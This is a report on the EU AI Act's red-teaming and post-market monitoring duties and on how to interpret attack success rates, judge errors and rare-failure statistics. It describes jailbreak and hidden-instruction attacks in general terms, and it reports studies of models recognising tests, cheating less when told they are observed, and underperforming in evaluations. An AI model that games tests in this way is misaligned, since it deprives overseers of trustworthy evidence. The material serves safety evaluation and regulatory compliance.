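# Red-team evidence for the EU AI Act's duties on pre-release testing and post-market monitoring

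## What the AI Act requires providers to test, monitor and document

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Its testing duties fall on the provider, which is the company, person or public body that develops an AI model or system, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. These duties apply whether the product is free or paid, and whether the provider is based inside or outside the EU. A user of the system, such as an employer that screens job applicants with software it bought, is called a deployer and has separate duties.

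In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The law firm Osborne Clarke has published a marked-up copy, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which shows the wording now in force alongside the wording it replaced.

Two parts of the Act require providers to test before release and monitor afterwards. One covers the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind the leading chatbots. The other covers high-risk AI systems, meaning systems used in listed sensitive areas or in regulated products. Both can apply to the same product, because a model can be a component of a system, which is a finished application. For example, if a hiring tool runs on another company's general-purpose model, the toolmaker and the model's maker are each responsible for what they provide, under separate sets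 of articles.

### Red teaming

Red teaming is a form of testing in which people, or software acting for them, try to make a model or system behave harmfully or break its safeguards. Red teams search for inputs on which the system fails, whereas an ordinary performance test measures how well it handles typical inputs. Testers of a chatbot might take a request that it refuses, such as one for weapon instructions, and rephrase it as fiction, translate it or split it across several messages. Testers of a hiring tool might hide an instruction in a CV to rank the applicant first. The useful output is a record of what the testers tried, what happened and what the provider then changed.

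The Act calls red teaming "adversarial testing". Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before release from the Act's scope, except for testing in real-world conditions. The Act therefore does not regulate a laboratory exercise in itself, but the provider must have done the testing and have the records when it puts the product on the market. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Recital 13 explains that the ban should not prevent legitimate red teaming to check a system's compliance, where national law provides a defence for such work.

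### General-purpose models with systemic risk

A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and developers can build it into many products. The heaviest duties apply only to models with "systemic risk", which Article 3 defines as a risk specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also be able to spread at scale through the products built on the model. Finally, it must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to health, security, rights or society.

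That definition is hard to apply directly, so under Article 51 a model is presumed to have the relevant capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. The provider must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of the model meeting the capability condition or of learning that it will. The provider may argue at the same time that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate models on its own initiative, using criteria such as the number of registered users.

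Article 55 sets out what providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must do on top of the duties common to all general-purpose models. They must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art protocols and tools, which includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing" to find and reduce systemic risks (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*). The article sets no minimum number of testers or attacks, does not require outsiders to take part, and fixes no result that would bar release. Because the protocols must reflect the state of the art, one that is adequate for one model may be inadequate for its successor.

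The remaining duties in Article 55 apply throughout the model's life. The provider must assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from the model's development, release or use. It must track and document serious incidents and report relevant information about them, along with possible corrective measures, to the authorities without undue delay. It must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. The chapter on general-purpose models has no article requiring a monitoring plan, so the duties to assess risks from the model's use and to track incidents are together the legal basis for monitoring a released model.

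Article 53 obliges the provider to draw up technical documentation, keep it current and give it to the authorities on request. Annex XI lists the minimum contents. Section 2 of that annex, which applies only to models with systemic risk, requires a detailed description of the evaluation strategies and their results, including the criteria, the metrics and the method for identifying limitations. It also requires a description of the measures for "internal and/or external adversarial testing (e.g. red teaming)". The words "where applicable" introduce this second item, but Article 55 makes the testing mandatory for every model with systemic risk, so they probably allow for differences in how providers organise the work. Releasing a model under an open-source licence can exempt the provider from this documentation, but not if the model carries systemic risk.

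Companies that build on the model receive much less. Article 53 entitles them to information that lets them understand the model's capabilities and limitations and meet their own obligations. The minimum list in Annex XII includes items such as architecture, input formats and training data, but not evaluation results or red-team findings. The maker of a hiring tool may therefore have to ask for those separately or run its own tests.

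Much of the practical detail is in the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, whose Safety and Security chapter turns the duties of Article 55 into specific commitments. Providers may rely on it to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard (an official European technical standard) replaces it. According to recital 41 of the Omnibus, codes of practice have limited legal effect and give no presumption of conformity. A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

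### High-risk systems

An AI system can be high-risk in two ways. Annex III lists eight sensitive areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Annex I lists EU product laws, and it covers a system that is a product requiring third-party assessment under one of those laws, or a safety component of such a product. The European Commission's introductory guide, *AI Act*, gives as examples software that sorts CVs, scores exams or rates credit, and AI used in robot-assisted surgery.

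There are exceptions under both annexes. A provider may conclude that its Annex III system poses no significant risk, for instance because the system performs only a narrow procedural task, but must then document that assessment and register the system. This exception never applies to systems that profile people, as many hiring tools do. Products in Section B of Annex I, such as cars and aircraft, remain almost entirely under their own sectoral rules. The Omnibus moved machinery into Section B.

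Article 9 contains the core of the testing duty. It requires the provider to run a risk-management system throughout the AI system's life. The provider must first assess known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights in normal use, then consider reasonably foreseeable misuse and what it learns from the system in operation, and adopt measures in response. The remaining risk, for each hazard and overall, must be acceptable. Article 9 gives no figure for "acceptable", so the provider must judge what is acceptable and be able to defend that judgement.

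As part of this process, the provider must test the system to find the most suitable safeguards and to check that it performs consistently and meets the legal requirements. Testing may take place at any point in development but must be done before release, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider has defined in advance. Open-ended red teaming can reveal risks that nobody had thought of, but it does not by itself meet the requirement for predefined thresholds. For a red-team exercise to meet it, the provider would have to state before the exercise begins what counts as a successful attack and how many successes it will tolerate.

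Article 15 adds requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A high-risk system has to withstand errors and faults, and it also has to resist outsiders who exploit its weaknesses to alter its use, outputs or performance. The article lists several kinds of attack that technical measures should address where appropriate:

- data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data;
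- model poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with a pre-trained component;
- adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make the model err;
- confidentiality attacks, which aim to extract protected information;
- exploitation of flaws in the model itself.

Articles 9 and 15 require testing and resilience to attack but leave the method to the provider, and neither mentions red teams or adversarial testing. A provider could in principle rely on other evidence. For example, according to recital 19 of the Omnibus, a system that fulfils the essential requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 to the extent that its declaration of conformity under that law covers that part. Still, it is difficult to see how a provider could show that a CV-screening tool resists manipulated CVs if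 nobody had tested it with any.

Article 11 requires providers to prepare technical documentation before the system reaches the market. It must demonstrate compliance clearly and comprehensively, and Annex IV sets out its contents, including the test procedures, the data and metrics, the test logs, and all test reports "dated and signed by the responsible persons". Smaller companies may use a simplified form. Article 17 requires a quality management system with written policies and procedures for testing before, during and after development, record-keeping, and incident reporting. Providers must keep the documentation available to the authorities for ten years after release, but they generally have to keep the system's automatically generated logs for at least six months.

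Once a system is released, Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime, to check continuously that it still meets the requirements it met at the start. The provider must follow a monitoring plan that forms part of the technical documentation. Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents, such as a death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental-rights law, within fixed deadlines. Under Article 9, the provider must also use monitoring findings in its risk assessment, so a failure discovered in use should lead to a revised assessment and, where needed, new tests.

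### The timetable after the Digital Omnibus

The high-risk rules for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. By late 2025 the technical standards and many of the national authorities were not ready, and the Commission proposed a delay. The European Parliament (2026) adopted the agreed text on 16 June. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that it was published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

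| Duty | Date before the Omnibus | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models: Articles 53 and 55 | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models: fines under Article 101 | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models already on the market before 2 August 2025: compliance | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |
| High-risk systems in Annex III: Articles 8 to 15 and 17 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
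| High-risk systems in Annex I: Articles 8 to 15 and 17 | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Monitoring and incident reporting for Annex III systems: Articles 72 and 73 | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 on the wording; practical effect disputed |
| Monitoring and incident reporting for Annex I systems: Articles 72 and 73 | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2026 on the wording; practical effect disputed |
| Commission template for the monitoring plan | 2 February 2026, binding | 2 September 2027, voluntary |
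| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities: compliance | 2 August 2030 | Unchanged |

The Omnibus did not change the dates for general-purpose models. Their providers have had duties since August 2025, and the rules became enforceable a year later (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable*, 2026).

Whether a high-risk system must meet the new requirements depends on when it was first sold as well as on the dates in the table. If a system is on the market before the high-risk rules start to apply, the amended Article 111(2) brings it under the Act only if its design changes significantly after that date. Under Recital 39, the first unit of a given type and model sets the date of sale, so a provider may keep selling an unchanged design without meeting the new requirements. *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a client note from the law firm Orrick, describes the trigger as the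 system being "substantially modified". This wording resembles "substantial modification", which Article 3 defines, but Article 111 refers to "significant changes in their designs", which the Act does not define. For software that its provider updates every few weeks, the difference could decide whether the Act applies.

### Whether the delay covers monitoring and incident reports

The postponement in Article 113 applies to Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, which contain the classification rules, the requirements in Articles 8 to 15 and the provider's duties, including Article 17. Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX, which the postponement does not mention, and the Act's general date of application remains 2 August 2026. On a literal reading, the duties to monitor high-risk systems and report serious incidents are already in force, but the requirements that a provider would monitor against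 are not yet in force.

Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, an entry in a database of digital regulation, adopts the literal reading for systems under Section A of Annex I and describes the Omnibus as having brought their monitoring duties forward. The old Article 113 set a date of August 2027 for these systems and for all "corresponding obligations" in the Act, but the new text omits that phrase. On the same logic, Articles 72 and 73 would also apply now to Annex III systems, whose original date was August 2026. Orrick instead describes the obligations for high-risk systems in general as moving to December 2027 and August 2028, with no exception for monitoring or incident reports.

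The wording of Article 113 supports Digital Policy Alert's reading, but other provisions mean the duties have little to apply to for now. Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, has been postponed. The monitoring plan is part of technical documentation that no provider yet has to draw up, and the Commission's guidance on the plan is not due until September 2027. For machinery, the Omnibus requires equivalents of Articles 72 and 73 by August 2028, a date it says was chosen to align with the other high-risk rules. This suggests that the legislators saw the duties as a package.

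Article 111(2) is probably the most important of these provisions. It excludes systems marketed before "the date of application of Chapter III" from the whole Regulation, including Chapter IX, unless their design later changes significantly. If that date is December 2027 or August 2028, almost every high-risk system now on sale is outside Articles 72 and 73. But the phrase is not entirely clear, because Chapter III's section on notified bodies has applied since August 2025.

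Articles 72 and 73 seem to be formally in force but will probably have little practical effect until the high-risk requirements apply, though the Omnibus does not expressly settle the question. A provider that wants to avoid the risk could start collecting monitoring data and set up an incident procedure now, since it will need both later if it releases a new or redesigned system.

### Who supervises whom

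The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models. National regulators called market surveillance authorities check AI systems on the market, and every member state must have at least one. For medical devices and other products under Section A of Annex I, the authority is normally the regulator that already oversees the product. For banks, it is usually the financial supervisor.

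The Omnibus widened the AI Office's remit, giving it exclusive competence over many AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also made the underlying general-purpose model, and over AI in very large online platforms and search engines. Exceptions to the same-provider rule include regulated products, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. According to Recital 31, national authorities keep responsibility where specific sectoral supervision exists. A model developer that sells a recruitment tool running on its own model would answer to the AI Office for both. A start-up that builds a similar tool on a licensed model would answer to a national authority, which may have to go through the AI Office to obtain information about the model.

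Notified bodies are independent organisations that member states authorise to assess certain systems before release. Among the Annex III systems, only biometric ones currently involve a notified body, according to recital 43 of the Omnibus. The provider of a hiring tool carries out the assessment itself by checking its own quality management system, examining its technical documentation and declaring that the system conforms. Article 55 also does not require outside approval before a general-purpose model goes on sale.

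The people with the most reason to doubt a test result may therefore see it only after release, perhaps years later, and without having watched the test. They could be officials investigating an incident, or auditors who suspect that the provider chose easy attacks or left out the successful ones. The Act requires providers to keep a record for such readers but outlines its contents only in general terms, which leaves open what the record needs to contain before someone who distrusts the provider can rely on it.

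## What successful and failed attacks can prove

A successful attack proves that a weakness exists. If a tester hides an instruction in a CV and a hiring tool then ranks that applicant first, applicants can manipulate the tool in this way, however well it scores on other tests. If every attack in a campaign fails, the campaign proves much less, because it covers only the attacks the testers tried.

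A successful attack proves a weakness only for the version the testers attacked, with the settings, filters and standing instructions in place at the time, and for people with the same access as the testers. It does not show how often the attack would work or how much skill it takes. If testers broke a model with its filters switched off, the provider would have to repeat the attack with the filters on to learn whether the released product has the same weakness. A record that states these conditions lets a sceptical reader repeat the attack.

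A red-team campaign may report no successful attacks because the system is robust, or because the testers lacked skill, time or access, made too few attempts, or overlooked successes when they scored the outputs. A provider can check for some of these testing problems by having the same team attack a version with a known weakness, without telling the team what it is. If the team misses that weakness, its failure to break the real product is weak evidence that the product is robust.

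*Comparison requires valid measurement*, by Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft (2026), describes the search for individual failures as a type of "existence proof", which can be valuable without any statistics. Testers often then turn the results into percentages and compare them, and the paper criticises this practice.

### What an attack success rate measures

Red-team results are usually reported as an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that produce the forbidden behaviour under a stated protocol. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the name is misleading, since most studies count goals rather than attempts. A goal is a harmful request, such as for help with a phishing website, and testers may try many times to get the model to comply. If they try each of 100 goals 50 times and every goal succeeds exactly once, the rate is 2% by attempt and 100% by goal.

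This difference can decide which method or system looks better. One of the paper's examples is a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues of two jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to comply with requests it should refuse. On Meta's Llama 2 13B chat model, Huang's team reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for an established one. These rates measure different things, because the new method had 392 chances at each goal (eight responses under each of 49 settings), while the established method produced a single response per goal after 500 steps of optimisation.

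Chouldechova's team also sent 160 requests without any jailbreak to the smaller Llama 2 7B model, 50 times each, at a setting that makes responses more random. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. An earlier study had reported 31% for the same requests with one try each. The best jailbreak in that study reached 88%, though with a different judge. Much of the apparent power of a sophisticated attack may therefore come from repetition.

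The choice of prompts matters as much. The 160 requests were meant to violate AI companies' usage policies, but some asked for things like tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova's team judged that one of the ten requests about political activities clearly violated OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were harmless. A high attack success rate on such a set is weak evidence about safety. A provider could also easily lower its rate by adding crude requests that every current model refuses.

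Someone or something must also decide whether each response counts as a success. This judge is often another language model, and it makes mistakes. If α is the true success rate, the rate that testers should expect to observe is:

observed rate = (share of real successes the judge catches) × α + (share of harmless responses it wrongly flags) × (1 − α)

Chouldechova's team gives an example of two systems that both have a true attack success rate of 50%, scored by a judge that is 80% accurate on each. If the judge catches 76% of successes and wrongly flags 16% of harmless responses on the first system, the observed rate is 46%. If it catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 30% of harmless responses on the second, the observed rate is 60%. The second system looks less safe only because the judge makes different mistakes on it. When real successes are rare, false alarms can outnumber them.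 With a true rate of 0.1%, a judge that catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses would produce an observed rate of about 1.1%.

Changing the judge can reverse which model appears more vulnerable. In a study by Andriushchenko and colleagues that the paper cites, one jailbreak's success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet according to a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% according to a judge based on ChatGPT.

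Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions that together are enough to make a comparison of attack success rates meaningful. Conceptual coherence requires that the rates estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare, with success defined and attempts counted in the same way. Measurement validity requires that the prompts represent the harms in question and that the judge apply the intended definition accurately. To meet these conditions, they recommend writing down in advance what counts as success, which goals are of interest and what resources the attacker has, and then reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each system and attack method.

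A provider that reports a fall in attack success from 8% to 2% after adding a safeguard is making this kind of comparison. The auditor would need to know that the goals, the number of tries and the judge stayed the same. The auditor would also need to know that the judge was about equally accurate on both versions, because a safeguard can change the style of refusals, which can change the judge's errors. According to the paper, testers often cannot correct such problems afterwards unless they logged their data in great detail. A summary percentage in the technical documentation is therefore a poor substitute for the individual prompts, responses and verdicts.

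### Three calculations

If a test finds no failures in 1,000 independent trials, the upper limit on the true failure rate is about 0.3% at 95% confidence. With a failure rate of p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^1,000, which drops to 5% when p is about 0.3%. The limit is roughly three divided by the number of trials. Over 10 million uses of the same kind, the test cannot rule out about 30,000 failures, though the true number could be far lower, even zero. If the judge misses half of all successful attacks, the limit doubles to about 0.6%.

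By the same approximation, if the maker of a hiring tool sets its Article 9 threshold at one successful manipulation per 1,000 attempts, it needs about 3,000 independent trials without a failure to show at 95% confidence that the tool meets it. A threshold of one expected failure in 10 million uses would require about 30 million such trials.

**Repeated tries.** If each try independently has probability p of success, an attacker who makes k tries succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. At 1% per try, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is about 63%.

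| Success rate per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | more than 99.9% |
| 0.3% | 3.0% | 26% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

The middle row uses the upper limit from the first calculation. At that limit, a system that passed 1,000 trials without a failure would still have a 95% chance of failing at least once if someone made another 1,000 attempts.

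The formula assumes that every try has the same chance of success. But an average of 1% could also come from one prompt in 100 that always works and 99 that never do, however often they are repeated. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the average success rate for a single try on Llama 2 stayed near 20% under most settings. However, settings that made the output more random gave small chances of success to prompts that had previously had almost none, which sharply raised the share that succeeded at least once in 49 tries. Two systems with the same average can therefore differ greatly in how well they withstand a persistent attacker, and detecting that difference requires results for each prompt.

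**Near-duplicate prompts.** Suppose the 1,000 trials came from 50 templates, each with 20 variants that differ only in names and phrasing. If one variant fails, the others from its template will probably fail too, so the trials are not independent. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of items in a cluster and ρ measures how similar the results within it are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With m = 20 and ρ = 0.5, the divisor is 10.5, so the 1,000 trials are equivalent to roughly 95 independent ones. The upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.3% to about 3%, or 300,000 failures in 10 million uses. If the variants of each template always give the same result, the effective sample size is only 50 and the limit is nearly 6%.

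A provider cannot estimate ρ from a test with no failures, because all the results are the same. It has to use earlier tests or the way it generated the prompts. The cautious choice is to count templates instead of prompts, so the number of distinct templates is more useful to record in the file than the number of prompts.

### Attackers who adapt and failures too rare to see

All these calculations assume that future prompts will be drawn at random from the same pool as the test prompts, but attackers don't choose prompts at random. If one prompt in 10,000 from some pool works every time, a test of 1,000 prompts drawn from that pool will miss it about 90% of the time. The tester would then correctly conclude that the average failure rate is probably below 0.3%. But once someone finds and shares the prompt, everyone who uses it will succeed on every try. Attackers also learn from refusals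 and invent techniques after the test, and no statistical limit accounts for this.

Evidence that a model resists determined attackers has to describe how skilled the testers were, how long they worked, what they knew about the defences and whether they could change their approach after each failure. For general-purpose models with systemic risk, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires testers to be at least as good as the relevant misusers at drawing out a model's capabilities. If the testers fail, the result supports a statement such as "a team with these skills did not succeed in this time". This statement has no statistical margin of error, but it is closer to what a regulator needs to know about a determined attacker.

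Researchers have made more progress on failures that are merely rare. The same prompt can produce a refusal most of the time and a harmful answer occasionally. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates each prompt's probability of producing a harmful answer, called its "elicitation probability", either by sampling many responses or by using the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful output. Two sets of 1,000 prompts may both produce no harmful answers when each prompt is tried once, but if several prompts in one set produce one 2% of the time when repeated, that set is much more concerning.

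The chance of at least one failure when n prompts are each used once is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where each p is the elicitation probability of one prompt. Much of that risk often comes from the few most dangerous prompts, and a small test may contain none of them. To estimate how dangerous those prompts would be, Jones and colleagues convert each probability into a score, −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, suggests that the highest scores should rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts. The researchers fit that line to the ten highest scores in a test and extend it to larger numbers of prompts.

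The forecasting method was tested on requests to 2024 Claude models for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts of the risk from the most dangerous of 90,000 prompts, based on a test of 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all test sizes, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

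A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a limit calculated from zero failures does not show which prompts came close to failure. The forecasting method also has restrictions that matter for a compliance file. It relies on only ten data points, so a different sample can change the forecast. The researchers checked it on at most about 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested, while a popular model answers billions of requests a day. They also assumed that prompts after release resemble those in the test and that attackers do not adapt, so the forecast helps with scale but does not address determined attackers.

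### The Code's three tests of rigour

The Act calls for state-of-the-art evaluation, and Appendix 3.1 of the Code of Practice makes this more specific by requiring internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. These requirements apply to the evaluations in a full risk assessment, which a signatory must complete at least before release. Lighter checks during development are exempt. The glossary defines each quality and gives examples of how a provider may demonstrate it.

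| Quality | Meaning | Ways to show it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal validity | Results are as accurate as scientifically possible in the test setting and free of flaws in method that could undermine them | Large enough samples; measures of statistical significance and power; disclosure of the test's settings; control of confounding variables; keeping test data out of training; repeat runs under varied conditions; detailed inspection of outputs; blinding of human scorers or reporting how far they agree; readable reasoning traces; techniques to measure or reduce the model's ability to evade oversight; disclosure of how the provider creates and manages new tests |
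| External validity | Results can stand in for the model's behaviour outside the test | Documentation of the test environment, its differences from the real world and its diversity |
| Reproducibility | Others can obtain consistent results with the same data, code, methods and conditions | Successful peer review or reproduction by independent parties; secure release of data, code, methods, environments and elicitation techniques to the AI Office; use of public interfaces, standards and tools |

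The list is illustrative, and the glossary allows the right evidence for validity to vary with the risk and the method. A provider could meet one criterion and fail another. For example, if it runs 1,000 near-identical prompts on a model without its usual tools, another laboratory may reproduce the result exactly, but the result would be a poor guide to what users will encounter.

Attack results can be hard to reproduce because an AI system's responses vary. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) warns that an attack success rate applies to one session and that an auditor may not be able to reproduce it. The review suggests running the test several times to obtain an approximate benchmark. An auditor should therefore expect to receive a range of results from repeated runs, along with the exact model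 version and settings, and should not be alarmed if a single prompt gives a different answer the second time.

The Code does not apply to high-risk systems as such, but the maker of a hiring tool could use the same three headings to explain why its test results deserve trust. External validity may be easier to show for a narrow tool than for a general chatbot, because the maker knows what documents the tool will receive and can test it on realistic ones.

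### Models that recognise a test

External validity has become harder to establish because many models can tell a test from real use (evaluation awareness). In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. They scored each model on how reliably it rated test transcripts as more test-like than real ones. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the newest model from each of the three closed-source developers scored higher than its predecessors. In *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, Chow (2026) reported that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to close to the American level within a few months.

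These scores measure what a model can detect when asked directly, and Li and colleagues treat them as an upper bound on what it would notice unprompted. Part of the ability also seems shallow. When *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) separated a prompt's format from its context, the best open model scored only 0.622, and several others that had seemed good at detection fell to about chance because they had mostly been spotting the typical layout of a benchmark. A provider can counter this by formatting its tests like real traffic.

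It is less clear whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing test-related reasoning changed how often models acted covertly, and another in which it had at most a small effect on open-weight models' answers. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models at OpenAI on long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six did worse in the tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but naming the test's objective did. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the objective shifted the results in opposite directions.

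At least one recent model does seem to behave differently when simply told that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that it could complete by cheating. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Its predecessor cheated in 57% and 53% of runs, respectively. The author did the work in a couple of days on one kind of task and calls it very tentative.

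Developers now report evaluation awareness in their own models. Anthropic described its rates in Claude Mythos 5 as significant and noted that the model does not always mention it, so reading the model's reasoning will miss some cases. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that, for Claude Mythos 5.2, the company found signs that this awareness had shaped a choice in 43% of its automated audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of the size or direction of the effect. That objection seems right, since without this information a reader cannot tell how far to discount a good result. In an earlier case described in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model so often remarked that it was being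 tested.

In a compliance file, a model's ability to recognise tests weakens clean results most. If a model behaves well in a test it can recognise, the result is good evidence of how it behaves in such tests but weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. Li and colleagues note that a model may misbehave because it has worked out that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. A successful attack still proves that the model has a weakness in the test setting, but how often the attack succeeds there may be a poor guide to how often it would succeed in use.

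The Code of Practice already counts it as deception when a model detects an evaluation and underperforms, and Appendix 3.2 requires techniques that minimise the risk of deception during tests. Li and colleagues recommend publishing each test's results with a measure of how recognisable the test is. A provider can also compare the model's behaviour in tests with samples of real traffic, or change the model's internal activations. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently in tests and then adjusted its activations until it behaved in tests as it did with real users. Adjusting activations requires access to the model's internals, which most companies that build on another firm's model don't have.

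### The "security theater" charge

Some critics have questioned whether red teaming belongs in AI regulation at all. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?* (Feffer et al., 2024) asks whether it is security theatre, a measure that makes people feel safer without protecting them. The paper argued that companies and governments used the term "red teaming" so loosely, and for so many risks, that announcing it could reassure the public without informing them. Friedler and colleagues argued in 2023 that red teaming "cannot effectively assess and mitigate the harms" that arise when people use AI in society.

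Chouldechova and colleagues, who cite both papers, accept that red teaming has spread faster than understanding of its limits. They argue that testers can look for examples of failure without statistics, but must design the exercise as a measurement from the start if they want a failure rate. In 2024, Anthropic similarly described red teaming as a qualitative method that can lead to quantitative tests.

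This answers the charge only in part. The charge still applies to a provider that presents a failed attack campaign as proof of safety, however good the testers were. It also applies to a provider that relies on red teaming for harms that no single attack would expose, such as a hiring tool that ranks older applicants slightly lower across thousands of decisions. The provider has to compare outcomes between groups to find that kind of harm. For contested harms such as stereotyping, which Feffer's team called "dissentive risks", testers may not agree on what counts as a successful attack.

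The charge is much weaker when the record includes attacks that worked, the changes the provider made in response, and a second round in which testers tried to get past those changes. An auditor can check each step. If a file contains no successful attacks, the auditor should first ask how hard the testers tried.

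## Automated test suites, human red teams and controlled trials

How hard the testers tried depends partly on the kind of test they ran. An automated test suite sends a fixed set of prompts to a model and scores the responses by computer. A human red team changes its approach as it learns. A controlled trial gives some people access to the model and others only ordinary resources, then compares what the two groups achieve. A suite can run overnight, while a trial can take months, so providers run suites far more often.

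### What public benchmarks cover

Developers usually announce a model with its scores on public benchmarks, which are test suites that researchers publish so that anyone can compare models. A provider may be tempted to reuse those scores in its compliance file. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) examined how much one can learn from such scores about the risks in the Code of Practice.

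The Code names four risks that signatories must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyber offence, loss of human control over the model, and harmful manipulation. It also lists model features that could contribute to these risks. Prandi's team worked with 13 capabilities, such as writing software exploits, and nine propensities, such as a tendency to make things up. The team read the public documentation of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google and chose five benchmarks that these companies used, plus a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam. It left out pure tests of coding and mathematics. The six benchmarks contain 194,955 questions.

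Experts first labelled a sample of 597 questions with every capability or propensity that each question tests. Three language models then labelled the same sample. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed most closely with the experts, with a kappa score of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The team used it to label the whole collection, then decided which capabilities and propensities belong to which of the four risks, because the Code does not specify this.

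| Risk in the Code | Coverage reported by Prandi and colleagues | What the questions test |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 88.2% | Mostly factual errors and social bias; 642 questions concern manipulation, persuasion or deception |
| CBRN weapons | 1.7% | Mostly harmful or unlawful tendencies in general; 17 questions concern CBRN capabilities |
| Cyber offence | 0.8% | Mostly unlawful tendencies in general; 31 questions concern offensive cyber capabilities |
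| Loss of control | 0.4% | Mostly knowledge of ethical theories; no question concerns evading oversight, self-replication or automated AI research |

The 88% figure for manipulation is weak evidence that the tests cover that risk. The team added up the labels in five categories, and one question can carry several labels, so the share of distinct questions is probably lower. Most of the total comes from questions labelled as tests of "hallucination", and many of these are ordinary exam questions on which any wrong answer counts as a hallucination. Only about 0.3% of the collection concerns manipulation directly. If only direct questions are counted, the collection barely covers any of the four risks.

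The study covered six benchmarks. The researchers acknowledge that others existed and that companies also commission confidential evaluations, so their result describes the scores companies most often publish. A file built from those scores would contain almost nothing about the risks the Code treats as most serious.

A provider now has more public material to choose from. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, selected 1,188 questions on the four risks from 19 public benchmarks and ran them on 18 models. Part of the improvement comes from how the material was chosen, because this team searched for safety benchmarks while Prandi's used what companies reported. Coverage is still uneven across the risks. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% test only known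 risks that their designers had defined in advance.

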